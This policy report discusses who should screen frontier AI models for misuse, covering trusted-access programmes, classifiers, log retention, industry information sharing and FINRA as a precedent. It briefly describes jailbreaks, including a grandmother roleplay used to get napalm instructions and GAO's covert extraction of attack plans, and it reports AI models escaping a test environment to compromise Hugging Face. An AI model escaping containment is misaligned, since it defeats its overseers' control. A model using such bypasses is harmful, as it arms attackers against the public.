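# Who should screen for misuse of AI capabilities: industry, government or hybrid bodies

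## What is misuse screening, and where can it be done?

Misuse screening is the testing, vetting, filtering and monitoring that companies and governments do to stop people from causing serious harm with an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. People disagree about who should do the screening because these developers see how customers use their models and earn money from that use, while the harm from a computer attack on a hospital or the release of a pathogen falls mostly on outsiders.

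The definition of a frontier model determines whose models are screened, and it has changed over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, 2023) reserved the term for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A US executive order of the same year defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (quoted in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instead bases its definition on skill at cyberattack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

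### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. The paper distinguishes this from a mistake, in which nobody intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knows, in a deliberately broad sense of the word, that it is acting against the developer's intent.

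The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, does not count as misuse. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's own models got out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target it. Vetting customers would not have caught this, because no customer was involved.

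Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause great harm. Shah and colleagues concede that misuse and misalignment overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human. Their definition of misuse excludes groups that train their own models for attacks, because in those cases the developer intends the harm and its safeguards won't prevent it.

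### Why cyberattack and weapons dominate

Misuse includes cyberattack and weapons, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists large-scale disinformation, fraud and the generation of child sexual abuse material. Cyberattack and weapons dominate the policy debate, for rather different reasons.

There is strong evidence that attackers use AI in cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use it in their operations. In one competition, an AI system working on its own found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. It is harder to establish whether AI has increased the total scale or severity of attacks, because better detection would also increase the number of attacks recorded.

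For biological and chemical weapons, the argument rests more on the severity of the potential harm and on precaution. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices build weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that frontier AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. But an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The early ones found little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks.

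Both fields are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can be used for protection or for harm. Suppose a hospital hires a security researcher to test its defences. She gives a model a web application's code from before and after yesterday's patch, and asks it to find the flaw that the patch closed and write a working exploit, so that she can learn which of the hospital's servers are still open to attack. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a tool that Google's analysts found on an attacker's server doing nearly the same job. It compared popular web applications before and after patches, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. The researcher's request and the attacker's could be identical, and the model's developer cannot see the hospital contract that distinguishes them. Anderljung and colleagues made the general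 point in 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a model that refuses every such request also hampers defenders.

Events in 2026 made the matter more pressing. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could still state that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. By November Google was reporting attackers who automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human involved, a first, though these are two stages of an attack and not all of it. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, against a monthly average of 8 in 2025. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no patch exists; the count does not isolate AI's share.)

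GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), published the same week, describes how the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, obtained usable information for physical attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes that GAO accepted it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. The tests show that a determined amateur can get past the safeguards, but they don't establish how often this happens.

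### Six places to stop a request

*Testing before release.* The developer can test whether its model is able to do what the hospital's researcher will later ask of it. A capability evaluation gives the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. In the scheme that Shah and colleagues describe, a model that scores below a set threshold needs no special safeguards. If the model scores above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and a red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to get past them.

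The developer has the model and most of the skill, but it knows less about the adversary. Information on how states use AI for weapons is often classified, and a company that tests weapons work directly risks breaking national security law, so researchers use harmless proxies instead. Government agencies have the classified information, but in the United States they need developers' consent to get access to models. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Third parties can also contribute, since they have reportedly drawn stronger cyber capabilities out of some models than pre-release testing had measured.

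*Vetting of users.* The developer can next check who the researcher is. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the general public. OpenAI runs such a programme, Daybreak, for cyber defenders, and its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports what they have done with it. Two European Union cybersecurity bodies used frontier models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. OpenAI has a product to promote, but the figure suggests that a blanket refusal would block useful defensive work.

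Clearing the researcher requires confirming that the hospital hired her and that she does not work for a hostile intelligence service. The hospital can confirm the contract, but only a government is likely to know about the intelligence service. A developer already has the legal power to turn a customer away under its own terms. The US order also invites developers to choose trusted partners together with the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order gives no public criteria, so a security firm cannot tell whether it qualifies.

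Vetting also applies to an account, so a thief who stole the researcher's password would have her clearance. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into cloud systems to use the victims' AI quotas. An underground market resells such access.

*Filtering of requests and answers.* She then sends the request. Developers train their models to refuse harmful instructions, and many add a classifier, a separate AI system that labels requests or answers as dangerous or harmless and can block them. Her wording looks like an attacker's, so a classifier strict enough to stop the attacker will also block her by mistake, while a laxer one will let both through. Trusted access partly solves this problem, because the developer can loosen the filter for accounts it has vetted.

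Attackers can disguise what they want with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) describes a user who got instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Safeguards have improved since then. All four platforms in the GAO test refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but common bypassing techniques still worked.

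Filtering runs on the developer's machines while the user waits for an answer. The developer therefore has the information and the means to act, while a government office could hardly rule on each request in time. The government's role is to set a standard for the filters or, as GAO did, to attack them from outside and publish the result.

Screeners can monitor accounts over time if they keep records. One exploit for one hospital reveals little, but hundreds of exploits in a week, aimed at websites in another country, would reveal a good deal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattack, biological misuse and conventional weapons. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is or how much of it goes unnoticed.

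*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes monitoring as a means of detection and escalation, which reduces risk only if it leads to timely action such as human review or restricted access. Each company can monitor only its own service. The attacker's server that Google found was connected to several frontier models and to models running locally, so any one developer would probably have seen only a fragment of the work.

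*Reporting to others.* Suppose a thief does control the researcher's account. The developer can close the account, but it cannot arrest the thief, who can move to a competitor the same afternoon. The developer therefore has to warn others, and Anthropic says that it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Only the state can prosecute, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The state can also warn more widely than any company. For example, on 13 November the FBI issued an alert about an open-source attack tool that intruders had used since at least August against health care, finance and other sectors.

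The same order creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central office that receives warnings about software flaws, checks them and passes them to those who can act. It could help with a new vulnerability that the researcher discovered, but the order gives it no role in handling a developer's suspicions about her.

Some screening happens outside the model. A hospital can patch its servers and monitor its own network, and Google's analysts observe that today's automated attack tools leave traces because they sacrifice stealth for speed. In biology, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, so that a person with good instructions still lacks the material. Network owners and suppliers have the information and practical skill for these checks, but only a legislature or regulator can make them compulsory.

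Outside checks matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, no developer vets them, filters their requests or monitors their account. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of image models, makes the same point about account controls. Users can also remove built-in refusals. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's models for less than $200. Testing before release is still useful because the results can inform the decision whether to publish the parameters, which nobody can reverse.

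### Three families of body

Developers see the traffic on their systems and, as Anderljung and Korinek argued, have far more technical expertise than regulators. Governments hold classified knowledge of threats and can compel companies to comply. Independent assessors start without these advantages, but they can check the work of both developers and governments if given access. A body that screens for misuse has to combine what each of them offers. To see how it does so, one can ask who writes the rules, who sees the data, who decides, and who pays.

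| Test | Industry body | State body | Hybrid body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Developers, singly or through an association | Legislature or agency | Developers and agency together, or one drafts and the other approves |
| Who sees the data? | Developers and the assessors they hire | Agency, by consent or legal order | Both, within agreed limits |
| Who decides? | Company management or the association | Agency or court | Each side on part of the matter |
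| Who pays? | Developers | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | Developers, taxpayers or both |

Real arrangements fit the columns only loosely. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 looks like an industry arrangement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a voluntary pact with no formal enforcement, under which companies run internal controls, use third-party auditors and have a committee of their own board review the findings. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* points out that the administration had imposed export controls on one leading developer earlier in the year, and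 that a senior official has said it would probably do the same to another company that does not cooperate. If companies sign under that threat, the state has more say in the decisions than the accord's text suggests.

Executive Order 14409 comes closer to a hybrid. Developers volunteer their models and help choose trusted partners, while the NSA's director sets the threshold and judges which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises giving the director both roles, because nobody outside can catch an error. Outsiders cannot easily judge the wider framework either, because the administration finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation proposes that the checking be done by federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers they would assess, and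 that government agencies keep the final decision.

Government bodies also depend on their funders, and they can lack the staff to use their powers even when they have all the legal authority they need. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now named CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The article also describes staff departures and a request that the centre report informally to a White House office.

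## What do developers already screen, and what do they tell each other?

Government testers are few and depend on developers' consent, so developers do most misuse screening themselves, under rules they have written. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Each company judges whether its own model has reached a threshold, even though it wants to sell that model. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, recounts that Anthropic activated its stronger AI Safety Level 3 standards alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

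### One model, two releases

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

The safeguards on Fable 5 depend heavily on classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

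Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders, and the company wants its classifiers to block all of them. High-risk dual use includes much of the daily work of penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to restrict access to trusted users. The classifiers often allow low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still block a large fraction of it. Benign work, such as debugging and patching, should pass.

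The hospital's security researcher, who wants a working exploit for a flaw patched yesterday, falls into the high-risk group. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits partly because attackers, too, can work backwards from a patch to an exploit.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak may then get answers to requests within the margin without reaching anything dangerous, but ordinary users have more harmless requests refused. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that the system falls back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about computer security or biology, so the rate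 for a working biologist could have been much higher. IntuitionLabs reports that an August update cut the biology reroutings by roughly 85%, which suggests that the first version had stopped a good deal of normal research.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

A developer can tolerate many false alarms if a flagged user only gets a weaker answer. Closing accounts or calling the police on the same evidence would be reckless, because serious misuse is so rare that even a very good classifier will mostly flag innocent people.

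Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose a service handles 100 million sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would produce 9.5 true hits on average (10 × 0.95) and about 100,000 false alarms (100 million × 0.001). Roughly one alarm in 10,500 would be genuine.

Now add a second stage, perhaps a larger model that reads the whole conversation. It keeps 95% of the true hits and removes 99% of the false alarms, which leaves about 9 genuine cases among 1,000 false ones. If a human reviewer needs ten minutes for each case and works eight hours a day (also invented figures), the staffing looks like this:

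| Point at which people start reading | Genuine cases a day | False alarms a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9.5 | 100,000 | About 2,080 |
| After the second stage | About 9 | 1,000 | About 21 |

So people can review what the second stage flags, but they could hardly keep up with what the first stage flags. Even after the second stage, they would read more than a hundred innocent conversations, some of them private or commercially sensitive, for every bad one. The 99% reduction also depends on the second stage not repeating the first one's mistakes. If both models wrongly flag the same harmless questions about exploits, many more false alarms will reach reviewers.

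False alarms matter more here than missed cases. Raising the first classifier's catch rate from 95% to 99% would catch less than half a case more a day, while halving its false alarm rate would flag 50,000 fewer harmless sessions. The result also depends on how common misuse is. With 1,000 malicious sessions a day instead of 10, the same two stages would flag about 900 genuine cases along with 1,000 false alarms, so almost half the alarms would be real. Outsiders would need to know that base rate to judge a developer's screening, but the published threat reports do not include it.

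### Records of the traffic

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore began keeping traffic for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. It also wanted to catch people using stolen customer credentials, who can be detected only by their unusual behaviour.

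Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, because strict rules govern who may see their legal papers or drug-safety reports. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Anthropic announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can store the records in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattack, biological misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find staff to handle the alerts. In early December the scheme was still not generally available, and some customers were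 exempt from retention in the meantime.

OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related interactions but sends the resulting signal to OpenAI. The signal does not expose the prompts or the answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's arrangement should work well against a thief who has stolen a hospital's password, because the hospital's security team can recognise that the work isn't the hospital's. It should work less well when the people who receive the flags are the ones misusing the model, which makes the initial vetting of customers more important.

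When reviewers confirm misuse, a developer can close the account. Anthropic and Google also publish selected cases, including that of the attacker's server that Google's analysts found. In June, Anthropic promised to give US government partners its threat reports before publication and to notify them of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns.

### Who gets past the filters

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes. Anthropic first gave access to organisations it chose. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April that launch partners would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. These partners included Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to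 $100 million in usage credits.

In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, which is good evidence that defenders gain from access to such a model.

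A criterion like that favours the owners of very large systems over small security firms. In October Anthropic opened a wider route, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*, and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier. OpenAI sets out conditions for each of the two tiers in its programme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, validation of flaws | Identity or business verification, description of the work, multi-factor login |
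| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of relevant work, staff background checks, stricter account security |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Proof of authority to test such systems, in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | Identity and trust checks; individuals also need a physical security key |
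| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Penetration testing, exploit development, specialised cyber models | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

A security firm applying for Red Team Access can present a recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with offensive-security certificates. It must also supply a redacted test report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months.

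If the hospital's researcher works alone, she'll struggle to qualify. She can get Defense Access, which lets her validate flaws but not develop exploits. Even a firm that Anthropic has approved needs a second approval to use Claude on a client's behalf. OpenAI also restricts exploit development, allowing it only through Daybreak Red, which individuals normally cannot apply for. But it lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation.

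Neither company lifts every safeguard. Anthropic's programme loosens only the cyber filters, so the biology filters remain. It also forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and some other recent models for Daybreak Blue users, and even Daybreak Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

Whether to admit an applicant is mainly the company's decision. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the grounds for deciding, including whether Anthropic can confirm what an organisation does and whether someone could force that organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign grid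 operator's application may depend on that government too.

Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days. The company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI warns that even a commercial contract does not guarantee admission. Neither company's programme description includes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company. Still, a security firm can read these criteria before it applies, whereas the Federation of American Scientists found no such criteria in the US executive order's provision for trusted partners.

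### What rivals share

Developers have built a channel for warning one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, whose Grok was one of the four platforms in the GAO test, is not on that list.

All the member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what it covers:

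- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it, and members can share details of the people behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in developing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information they receive under its sharing agreement only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or detecting misuse. The Forum's February update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks through a system designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It credits the exchange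 with concrete improvements in safety but gives no figures. The agreement is not public, as a commenter observed in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum enforces it, if at all.

The definition of a threat seems to cover someone who tries to get around a model's safeguards, since that person is manipulating the model, but it does not obviously cover a customer who openly asks for help with an attack, is refused and loses the account. A competitor would want to know about that customer too.

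Governments mostly don't take part in this information sharing. In May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them, and it planned to bring in other frontier developers as well. It also argues that sharing must not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in avoiding that duty, but it would give companies a real incentive to withhold information.

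The members also have a commercial reason to cooperate. In April Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor extracts a model's answers in bulk to improve its own. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter. If they are right, rivals can share data about suspicious customers when they have a common opponent. It is less clear whether they would be as quick to tell each other about their own embarrassing failures.

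### When a developer calls the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers examined the account to decide whether its owner had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". These facts come mainly from a letter that OpenAI sent to Canada's AI minister. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities".

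The account's owner killed eight people on 10 February 2026, five of them students at the local secondary school, as Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reported. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

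The ban also failed, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The shooter had a second account despite systems meant to stop banned users from returning, and OpenAI discovered it only after the police had released her name.

Some reported details of the case are less certain. Edelson, a law firm with an interest in the matter, relays in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral, but CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) described the uses that raised the alarm as "unspecified". Outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was without seeing the conversations.

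OpenAI has since changed its position. Its vice-president Ann O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, a reposted news story.

The case does not prove that the original threshold was too high, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts led to nothing. If a company passed on every alarm, it would swamp the police, as the invented figures above suggest. But people had read this account and taken it seriously enough to discuss a referral, so it was presumably far more likely to point to a real threat than an alarm nobody had reviewed. OpenAI set, applied and revised the threshold on its own. The police never had the chance to check the warning against their own files.

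### Should developers keep the job?

Developers can act faster than anyone else. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls on the model. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. An agency without access to the model and its traffic would have struggled to do this.

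The episode is also evidence of the developers' technical knowledge. Anthropic ran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models. Several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the report revealed much less danger than it first seemed to. However, Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion while its product was off the market. Anthropic also says that CAISI's testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the source for this is its own post.

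Developers' own tests miss some vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the United States and Britain found a range of vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers, both before and after deployment. Anthropic could fix them because it had voluntarily given the testers access. A developer that refused access would have kept the same weaknesses without knowing it. This supports outside testing, but developers could still run the filters themselves.

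Competition is a more serious problem because one careful company cannot solve it. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Attackers would then go to the least careful supplier. Competition for customers also affects monitoring. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June, business customers objected, and by September it had announced an alternative. The alternative may well be better for privacy, but the potential victims of an undetected attack had no comparable influence over it.

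Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that publish the most detail, have different standards. An independent researcher who passes Anthropic's identity check can get looser defensive filters on its Mythos models. At OpenAI, the same researcher needs a physical security key and still gets standard safeguards on Astra. Either policy could be reasonable, but an attacker with a convincing false identity can choose between them. The industry has not yet agreed on how to describe a jailbreak's severity, though Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

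Anthropic sees a role for institutions other than developers. When it launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such work, and after the export controls it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A company that expects its rivals to be less careful has commercial as well as public-interest reasons to want rules that bind them too.

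## What can be learned from industries that police themselves?

Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and makers of synthetic DNA have each set up an industry body to hold firms to common standards. Like AI developers, these firms can lose business if they spend money on safety and their competitors don't, and outsiders bear much of the harm when something goes wrong. The bodies differ most in what they can do to a firm that won't cooperate. A broker can lose the right to trade and a nuclear operator may lose its insurance, while a DNA maker can decline to join.

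### FINRA and the brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees about 3,200 US brokerage firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A government agency supervises it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA for frontier AI.

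FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Its legal basis is the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets an association of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the US securities markets. Title 15 of the U.S. Code lists the conditions for registration. The association must be able to enforce the law and its own rules against its members. Members must have a fair say in choosing the directors, but at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and have no tie to a broker. The association may not fix commissions or minimum profits, or restrict competition more than the Act's purposes require.

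Those last conditions address the danger that members will run the body as a cartel. A few large AI developers could do something similar by writing safety rules that only they can afford to follow.

The law requires brokers to register with the SEC and join FINRA. Expulsion from FINRA therefore amounts to expulsion from the industry, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains in its account of a constitutional challenge to the organisation. Panels that include industry representatives can hear disciplinary cases, and the SEC can review most of the decisions. But an expulsion after an expedited proceeding takes effect immediately, so a firm could be out of business before the SEC considers its appeal. Even so, a broker has more recourse than a security firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away.

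FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives these figures for the year's work:

| Activity in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Routine, risk-based examinations of firms | 970 |
| Examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern | More than 6,500 |
| Cases referred to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement | 1,729 |
| Fines | $77.6 million |
| Restitution ordered for investors | $17.1 million |
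| Individuals barred | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 4 |

FINRA and its predecessors used to expel and bar many more firms and people. Between 2004 and 2008 they expelled an average of 21 firms and barred 433 people a year, when the industry had about 50% more firms than it does now. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports a law firm's count of disciplinary actions, which fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025. These declines are consistent with brokers behaving better or with FINRA becoming more lenient. The public would face the same ambiguity if an AI body published only its sanctions.

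Members pay for this through fees that depend on their revenue, their trading volume and the number of people they register. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts operating expenses for the year at $1,224 million, more than a hundred times CAISI's annual budget. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, down from 4,200 a year earlier, after voluntary buyouts.

FINRA leaves fines out of its operating budget and its pay decisions, because an organisation that depended on fines would have a reason to impose them. Its board or finance committee must approve each use of the fine money. A body that depends on its members' fees might instead go easy on them. In 2025, a year of heavy trading and high fee income, FINRA's board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms while the organisation was cutting staff. FINRA describes the staff cuts as an efficiency measure and the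 rebates as the return of a surplus, which may well be right. It must also file fee changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment, so members would find it hard to cut its funding quietly.

The SEC supervises FINRA by approving or rejecting its proposed rules, inspecting its programmes and sometimes reviewing FINRA's examination of a particular firm to see what it missed. The SEC began 21 programme inspections in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024). GAO audits the SEC's supervision every three years. The public learns little from these checks, because the SEC judged its specific findings too sensitive to publish.

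### The Stanford warnings

This structure failed badly in the 2000s. Allen Stanford's firm sold certificates of deposit from an offshore bank, with returns that were consistently too high to be plausible. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) found that FINRA's predecessor received credible information from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be fraudulent. One source was the SEC, whose Fort Worth office sent a five-page letter in July 2005 explaining why the bank's stated investment strategy could not have produced such returns.

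Staff in the Dallas office cut short the investigation that followed because they worried that offshore certificates might not count as "securities", which would have left FINRA's predecessor with no authority over them. The firm was fined $10,000 for its advertising. The Dallas staff did not pass the SEC's letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008, and they had no procedure for deciding when a warning was serious enough to send up. FINRA also lacked a central database of complaints, so no single employee knew about all the warnings. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009.

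Bernard Madoff's fraud was larger, with estimated losses of $64 billion, but Bowsher and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had warned FINRA about it. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate, and concealed that business from its examiners. The examiners relied almost entirely on what firms told them, and Bowsher's committee recommended checking members' data against independent sources such as outside banks and auditors. All four committee members sat on FINRA's board as public representatives, which makes their harsh findings more persuasive. However, their lawyers did not interview the SEC, so the report gives only one side of why that federal agency, which had its own suspicions, took until 2009 to act.

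A body that screens for AI misuse could repeat both failures. One developer might report a suspicious biology customer, a second might report the same person under another name, and an agency might hold a third clue, but nobody would connect them. An examiner who relied on a developer's own account of its filters would make the same mistake as Madoff's examiners. Examiners could avoid this by testing the filters directly, as government testers did with Anthropic's classifiers.

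### What would carry over from FINRA?

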